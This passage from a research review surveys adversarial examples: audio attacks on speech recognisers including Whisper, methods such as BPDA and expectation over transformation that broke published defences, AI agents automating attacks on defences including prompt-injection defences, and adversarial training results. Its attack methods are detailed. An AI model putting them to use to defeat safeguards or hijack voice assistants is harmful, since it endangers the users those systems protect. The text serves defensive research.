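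In their test of how audible the changes were, listeners reported background noise in 19% of clean recordings, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The masked changes were still somewhat audible, since listeners who heard a clean recording and its masked version together picked out the clean one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Playing adversarial audio through a loudspeaker

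A room adds echoes that depend on its size, its surfaces and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. The room impulse response h describes this effect; it is the sound that reaches the microphone after a single sharp click. The recorded signal is the convolution of x with h, so each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the current sample of x and many earlier ones. An attacker who does not know the room can optimise x over many simulated rooms.

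Qin and colleagues optimized adversarial audio across 1,000 simulated rooms and tested it in 100 others. Their earlier masked examples never worked in the test rooms. The new examples produced the exact target transcription in 63% to 65% of cases, or about 50% when they also had to stay close to the masking threshold. Listeners still heard noise in 83% of these constrained examples, compared with 6% of clean recordings in the same study. The paper reports no success with a real loudspeaker and microphone.

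Other researchers had succeeded with real equipment, but only under narrow conditions, such as access to the room beforehand or a chamber without echoes. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) made recordings to attack Kaldi without information about the room, and played each one five times in a laboratory with adjustable echo. At the shortest echo time, at most 5 of 20 recordings in any setting produced the exact command at least once, and at the longest, at most 2 did. One recording worked in an office with the loudspeaker outside the open door.

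Surprisingly, recordings optimised for a wide range of simulated rooms did better than those tailored to the laboratory. When speech was the starting material, the recogniser got 42.2% of the command's words wrong, compared with 65.0% for the tailored version. An attacker needs only one recording that works, so these results show that the attack is possible. However, the perturbations were much louder than the near-silent changes that work on a digital file. In the most successful setting, the speech was on average only 7.6 dB stronger than the added noise, or about 2.4 times its amplitude.

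### Limited transfer between recognisers

Targeted adversarial examples made for one speech recogniser rarely fool another, although those made for image classifiers can often transfer. *SoK*, a 2020 survey of attacks on speech systems, describes an experiment designed to make transfer as easy as possible. The targets were the second and third most likely transcriptions of each recording, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Transfer was still close to zero, even between recognisers trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed.

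Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause. On DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser for nine spoken digits and trained five copies of it. Between these copies, 42% of targeted examples transferred. They then changed one part at a time:

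| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers in place of the fixed frequency features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, not one character per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Several words per recording | 4% |

The figures for output type and sentence length fit the idea that a target sentence transfers only if nearly all of its characters do. If each of 50 characters independently had a 95% chance of transferring, the whole sentence would transfer about 8% of the time. It is less certain how much each factor matters in a full-sized recogniser, because the effects appeared only in a recogniser too simple for real use.

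Many later recognisers first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, a method called self-supervised pretraining. Adversarial recordings made using some of these models can also work on others. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) made 85 such recordings using two pretrained models together and tried them on other models. The L2 norm of the perturbations was about 3% of that of the speech. Six models pretrained on similar data transcribed between 50% and 81% of the target words as intended. The figure was about 20% for two models pretrained on different data and less than 8% for four models without this kind of pretraining. Olivier and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training leads different models to learn overlapping features, which a perturbation can exploit in all of them.

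Causing errors of any kind is easier than making a model output a chosen sentence. The four models that resisted the chosen sentences still had word error rates of 63% to 91% on the same recordings. In a small study, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) tested several recognisers and human listeners on recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Kaldi's error rate rose from 32% to 49%, while the listeners' rose only from 7% to 10%. Lack of transfer remains a problem for attackers who want a particular sentence. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, note that most methods still make examples for one specific model.

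### Random and adversarial noise on Whisper

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio and is unusually robust to background noise. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested whether this also protects it from attacks. The paper measured background and adversarial noise by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the L2 lengths of the speech and the noise. The two are equally long at 0 dB, and the noise is a hundredth as long as the speech at 40 dB. The table gives word error rates for Whisper and for an older recogniser, a SpeechBrain Transformer.

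| Model | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper small, English only | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Whisper medium, English only | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

For the two larger models, an attack did about as much harm as random noise with 100 times the norm. The √d law describes the distance to a single boundary, so it does not directly predict a word error rate, but for a ten-second recording of 160,000 values it gives a factor of 400, which is within a factor of about four of the measured result.

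Under white noise, Whisper small had about half the error rate of the similarly sized SpeechBrain model, but it was only slightly better under attack. Training on a large and varied collection of speech therefore improved robustness to random noise much more than robustness to attack. Larger Whisper models did better under both.

Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They had to give extra weight to the first word of the output, which was especially hard to change. The attack succeeded on 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, but each success rate comes from only 17 recordings. They set a minimum SNR of 30 dB for a success but report an average of 26.6 dB for successes on the largest model, so that model's 82% success rate is doubtful.

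Multilingual versions of Whisper have another weak point, because they identify the language before they transcribe. A 30-step attack on language identification alone, at 45 dB, raised the error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of the training data. As a defence, Olivier and Raj added Gaussian noise to the input of Whisper base before transcription. This reduced its error rate under a 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised its error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

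Attackers can also prepare a single sound to use on every recording. *Muting Whisper* (2024) introduced a 0.64-second clip that makes Whisper transcribe nothing when played before any speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that this attack raised Whisper small's word error rate to 99.52%, and that adversarial training brought the rate close to its level on clean audio. But adversarial training did not protect equally against other kinds of change. An attack that alters speech features instead of the waveform still caused a character error rate of 66.57% on Mandarin speech after one form of the training.

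### Newer recognisers and audio-language models

Rankings of newer recognisers also depend on the kind of noise. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested models under white noise and under attacks made separately for each recording. Among nine English recognisers, NVIDIA's largest Parakeet RNN-T model had the best white-noise score, 1.6 on a scale where lower is better, but the attacks raised its word error rate by 69.1 points. Wav2Vec 2.0 large had the worst white-noise score, 26.0, and the smallest rise under attack, 31.1 points. The white-noise score is adjusted for sound quality and the attack score is not, so only the rankings are comparable.

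The models' ranking changed again when Shah and colleagues applied one perturbation to all recordings. Wav2Vec 2.0 large had the largest rise, 16.6 points, and Whisper base the smallest, 2.7 points, although Whisper base had been the most vulnerable to attacks tailored to individual recordings. A model's resistance to one kind of attack therefore poorly predicts its resistance to another.

By 2026 researchers were also testing audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings. Tests with random noise use far louder disturbances than most attacks. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) uses white noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 down to −20 dB. At −20 dB the noise has ten times the amplitude of the recording, and the desired response is a refusal to answer. *EchoDistill* (2026) reports that severe noise reduced one model's accuracy from 76.56% to 59.33%. Training the model to answer noisy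 recordings as it answered clean ones raised its accuracy under severe noise to 62.94%.

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats resistance to deliberate attacks, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, separately from stability under everyday noise. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) adds random noise to recordings that already contain an adversarial perturbation. The attack, designed to keep models that answer in speech occupied, still worked when the added noise was small, but it weakened gradually as the noise approached the size of the perturbation. These perturbations were less fragile than the minimal ones of 2018, which a little random noise could undo.

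## How most defences were broken, 2017 to 2026

A defence can do well in a test because few adversarial examples lie within the stated distance, or because the attack used in the test cannot find them. The published robust accuracy looks the same in both cases. Defensive distillation kept the attacks of its time from finding adversarial examples without removing them, and most defences proposed over the following decade had a similar weakness.

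### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. They found three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
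- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence alters the input or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network in a long loop. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left at the end. If each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

Test results often contain signs that the evaluation was flawed. An attack should do at least as well with many steps as with one, and at least as well with full access to the model as without it. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Attacks should succeed more often as the perturbation limit grows, and they should always succeed when there is no limit, since the attacker could replace the whole image.

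### Recovering a usable gradient

Suppose a defence rounds each input value to the nearest tenth, and the input is a single value, x = 0.53, which rounds to z = 0.5. The network computes the score f(z) = 10z − 5.5, where a positive score means a wrong answer, so the score here is −0.5. A tiny change in x leaves z at 0.5, so the true gradient with respect to x is zero and a gradient attack never changes the input.

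Athalye and his co-authors' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), keeps the real rounding step g when computing the score but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the example this gives 10, so the attack increases x. A step of 0.015 takes x to 0.545, which still rounds to 0.5. A second step takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and raises the score to 0.5. The attack succeeds with a total change of 0.03, just inside the usual limit of 8/255.

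The substitute works because rounding changes its input only slightly. Carlini and Wagner had treated MP3 compression the same way when they attacked speech recognition. If a step changes its input more drastically, the attacker needs another smooth function that approximates that step. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute to compute the score as well as the gradient made some attacks much weaker and others useless. An attacker can also compare scores at points further apart instead of using gradients. In the example, the scores at 0.50 and 0.56 are −0.5 and 0.5, so the attacker can tell which way to change the input.

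For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over k random draws of the transformation t, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Suppose the true slope for one input value is 1, but the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each measurement. A single measurement has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the average of 100 measurements has the right sign 98% of the time.

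This method grew out of work on physical objects. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still misclassified many of the photographs. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues optimised a perturbation over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. A defence that resizes or crops images at random poses much the same problem for an attacker as a moving camera.

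Some defences replace the input with the nearest image that a generative model can produce, and finding that image takes a long loop of many steps. The attacker can avoid the loop with a change of variables, writing the input as x = h(z), where h is the generator, and adjusting z. This restricts the search to images the generator can already produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged, so the gradient only has to pass through h and the classifier.

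### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The original papers presented all nine, without proof, as robust to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

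| Defence | Form of obfuscation | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (ImageNet) | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

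Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to reduce the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but the encoding mainly disrupted the gradient that attacks use. Their own results included a warning sign, since examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their full-access attack reduced it only to 80%.

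The paper that proposed the resizing defence called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible", but averaging over a sample of the patterns was enough to break the defence. Another defence switched off activations at random and had been tested only against an attack with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to zero.

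Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from a generative model. The change of variables would have defeated the defence if its search for the similar digit had been exact, but the search was inexact and altered the attacker's images. An attack with BPDA succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the reported figures.

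### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more new defences with adaptive attacks: the share rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had already faced such attacks, and got around every one. The table shows seven of them, all on CIFAR-10 with L∞ limits.

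| Defence | Limit | Original tests | New attack | Main problem with the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% | Gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% | Attack loss unsuited to the classifier |
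| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% | No averaging over random draws |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Loss could rise without changing the answer |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image alters which activations survive, so the loss jumps about and its gradient is a poor guide to what happens slightly further away. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies and followed that instead.

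The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel value could change by 0.5, and cited the decline to that level as evidence against gradient masking. But a change of 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and then another logarithm, and numerical error in these steps destroyed the gradient. Removing the unnecessary operations and using Carlini and Wagner's logit objective reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class from several starting points reduced it to below 5%.

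Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. The original attacks on it stopped too early, after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different kind reduced it to zero.

One of the thirteen defences tried to use the difference between random and adversarial perturbations by adding random noise to an input and rejecting the input if its logits shifted too much. This caught minimal adversarial examples, which a little noise can undo, and examples with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of them, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. A detector for altered speech recordings did little better, raising the median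 change an attacker needed from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 amplitude levels.

Some defences made adversarial training less effective. An adversarially trained ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs them, kept 32% accuracy, compared with over 40% for the same network with adversarial training alone, probably because the training attack couldn't find the worst perturbations through the defence, so the network never learned to resist them. Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training less effective in 2018.

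None of the new attacks needed new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that for any given attack, one can build a weak defence that stops it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test can still catch the most common mistakes. Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks with fixed settings into one test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

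Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They begin with steps twice the permitted change, to explore widely. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and resume from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

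$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's logit, and the denominator is the gap between the highest logit and the third highest. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −3/4, so the inflated logits that protected defensive distillation would not affect it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and tries nine wrong classes as targets.

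The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to an image, submits up to 5,000 altered versions to the network and keeps the changes that help. Using different attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the attack with the new loss left none.

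Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched later in 2020, made this the common test. It fixes the images, the distance measure and the perturbation limit, runs AutoAttack on every entry and offers the networks for download. Entries should have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output each time and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradient, and without them the ranking would be unreliable. Researchers can submit results from stronger adaptive attacks, which lower an entry's score. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes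 AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and it does not replace an attack designed for a particular defence. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' attack, designed for that network, left it with 0.16%. The two approaches did about equally well against ME-Net. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial inputs.

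### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that appeared to need neither adversarial training nor much extra computation. It gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combined predictions from many of the network's layers. Its rule for combining them, CrossMax, rescales the layers' scores and, for each class, takes one of the higher values instead of the average, so that no single layer can dominate. Attacks that started from a blank image produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which researchers had previously seen in networks that really were robust.

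*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence's loss surface was full of spikes, caused largely by the random noise. The researchers made adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averaged its layers' predictions, then used those examples to attack the version with CrossMax. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at the 8/255 limit. Each row from the fourth on adds to the row above.

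| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, other step counts, logit objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but it contained a bug. Each round of the attack measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the change could grow by 8/255 each round. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error and showed that 20 rounds could produce changes of up to 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images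 and checking them with a separate program.

Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under attacks that stayed within the limit. He argued that some successful attacks changed what people saw. At a lecture, most of the audience labelled an altered image of a house as a road, as the network did. That was one of only two images, and the audience chose from a short list of classes, so it is weak evidence about the attacks in general. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were recognisable and others were not.

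### AI agents as attackers

By 2025, breaking a defence was largely a matter of applying known methods carefully, so the task suited AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of published defences and added 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images.

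The agent had to work in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend this to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, most often because a defence altered its input with complicated Python code that was hard to convert into array operations. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version did not contain. When a defence still had obfuscated gradients at the last stage, the agent never found the remedy.

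In the final version of their study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) raised their agents' combined success rate to 37% on published defences and 87% on the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences. The agents used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and later models are far better at programming.

Agents have since attacked defences for language models too. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants greatly improved attacks on three defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that repeatedly revised attack programs outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes such automated searches as the minimum test for any new defence. These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks need human designers.

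Some defences remain hard to judge even with better attackers. In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that research on language models has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label with a perturbation of at most 8/255. There is no comparable limit on how an attacker may reword a request to a chatbot, and whether the reply is harmful can be a matter of judgement. Even for the simpler problem, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

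### How much access attackers have

Some designers reply that assuming full access overstates the practical threat, since few real attackers have a system's weights and code. The team that designed the image transformations tested in 2018 considered it crucial that an attacker could not predict the random choices. They also told Athalye and colleagues that one transformation, which rebuilds an image from patches of others, might resist attacks better if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked.

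Croce and Hein's results lend this some support. One CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, lowered this only to 66.77%, while the full set of attacks lowered it to 26.93%. An attacker limited to Square Attack and 5,000 queries would have found the network about as robust as reported.

Secrecy protects some networks much less than others. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, lower than any of the three gradient attacks did, because the defence interfered only with gradients. Tramèr and colleagues say that even attacks using only the final label can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough. A designer may reasonably claim robustness against a weaker attacker, but the papers that proposed these broken defences claimed robustness against an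 attacker with full access. Athalye and colleagues accept that some details can stay secret, but think a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit queries.

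## Adversarial training and the accuracy it has reached, 2017 to 2026

Both ICLR 2018 defences that withstood Athalye and colleagues' attacks used adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had made this training practical in 2014 with a one-step attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single step with a search of several steps. Nearly all the networks that now rank highest for robust accuracy use a version of this method.

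### Training with an attack inside it

Mądry and colleagues wrote training and attack as a single min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that worst loss. If the worst loss were small for every image, no perturbation in Δ could fool the network. In practice the inner search is approximate, so training provides no such guarantee.

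Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the inner search by repeating the fast gradient sign step with a small step size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the permitted set. Under an L∞ limit, it clips each value to within ε of the original. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, α is 2, and a random offset moves a value from 100 to 103 at the start. If every gradient step increases the value, it moves to 105, then 107, and stops at the upper limit of 108.

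Each training update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random perturbation within the limit to each one.
2. Run PGD on the images for a fixed number of steps, leaving the weights unchanged.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using only the perturbed images.
4. Update the weights as in ordinary training.

The third step treats the perturbed images as fixed data, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst loss. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the worst loss still fell steadily in training.

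The inner search could also have stopped at poor local maxima. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had almost the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

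The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this computation in forward passes through the network. An ordinary update takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, and each attack step adds about two. By this measure, an update takes nearly six times as much computation with the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and about 28 times as much with the 40 they used on MNIST.

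### The results of 2017

On MNIST, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of digits correctly when they were clean and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A one-step attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, at the 8/255 limit, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

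These scores are now of historical interest, but the CIFAR-10 figure has held up unusually well. Under AutoAttack, the team's network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below the original estimate.

Two other findings by Mądry and colleagues influenced later work. Training on one-step attacks at a large ε failed because the network learned to recognise the narrow range of examples these attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. Robust training also needed bigger networks. A small network that could learn to classify MNIST digits with ordinary training assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. They explained that a simple boundary may separate the images themselves, but separating the whole box of permitted changes around each image can require a much more complicated one.

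### From 44% to 74%

The RobustBench leaderboard compares later methods under the same limit. The table gives selected CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, all for L∞ changes of 8/255 except the TRADES entry, which used the almost identical 0.031.

| Main change | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| PGD training | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
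| TRADES loss | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Early stopping | 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Extra photographs and a larger network | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Revised network design | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Scaling study | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

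TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates two ways for a network to fail. It can misclassify the clean image, or it can classify the clean image correctly but have a decision boundary too close to it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

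The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on a clean image and 0.4 on the perturbed one, with a single rival class taking the rest. The clean loss is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.18. With λ = 5, the second term adds 0.92, so training favors making the two predictions agree over raising the 0.7. A larger λ generally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

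In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that plain PGD training could match the gains of most later methods, including TRADES, if it was stopped when robust accuracy on new images peaked. In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, even when a network fits its training data perfectly. But in adversarial training, they found that robust accuracy on new images peaked soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then fell, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. Their leaderboard entry, at 53.42%, uses a network twice as wide as the one in the TRADES entry, so the table alone does not show which method is better.

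Overfitting suggests a shortage of data, and more data did help. Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier to label half a million additional photographs, then added them to the training set. The clearest evidence comes from two 2020 entries with the same network design. The one trained without extra photographs reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy, while the one trained with them reached 91.10% and 65.87%.

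Generated images had a similar effect without new photographs. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images, can produce any number of new pictures after training on the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy also rose with network size. Among three 2021 entries trained on the same 100 million generated images, a small ResNet reached 58.50%, a wide network 63.38%, and a wider and deeper one 66.10%. Some methods also perturb the weights during training.

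The leaderboard's record has not changed since 2024. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's activations, seemed to raise it to 75.28% when added to the network that had scored 73.71%. An attack that passed gradients around the added operation then reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, lower than the network scored without MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% as the best result.

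Progress has been slower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is only 4/255, the leader in Bunzel's July 2026 figures is a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, at 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust figure may be too high, given what happened on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet images, an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse had 62.3% robust accuracy.

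### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 was unsolved simply because nobody had used enough computation. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on between 5 and 100 million generated images, and let each network see nearly every image only once. The images came from generators of different quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted the loss under attack to

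$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E′ does not. Better images lower E′ and change B′. The fitted law predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators left out of the fit, although it worked poorly for the generator with the worst images.

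Under the law, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. Ten times the computation is best used to train a network about 3.0 times as large on 3.3 times as much data. The previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, about one point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 73.71% record with their largest network, which they trained on the original photographs and 300 million different generated images, some used more than once.

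Larger compute budgets should bring much smaller gains. For one of the best generators, the fitted loss at 10²⁵ operations was 0.61, close to the floor of 0.56, at a budget thousands of times what the record network used. Even with perfect images, the law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the accelerators current at the time of the study.

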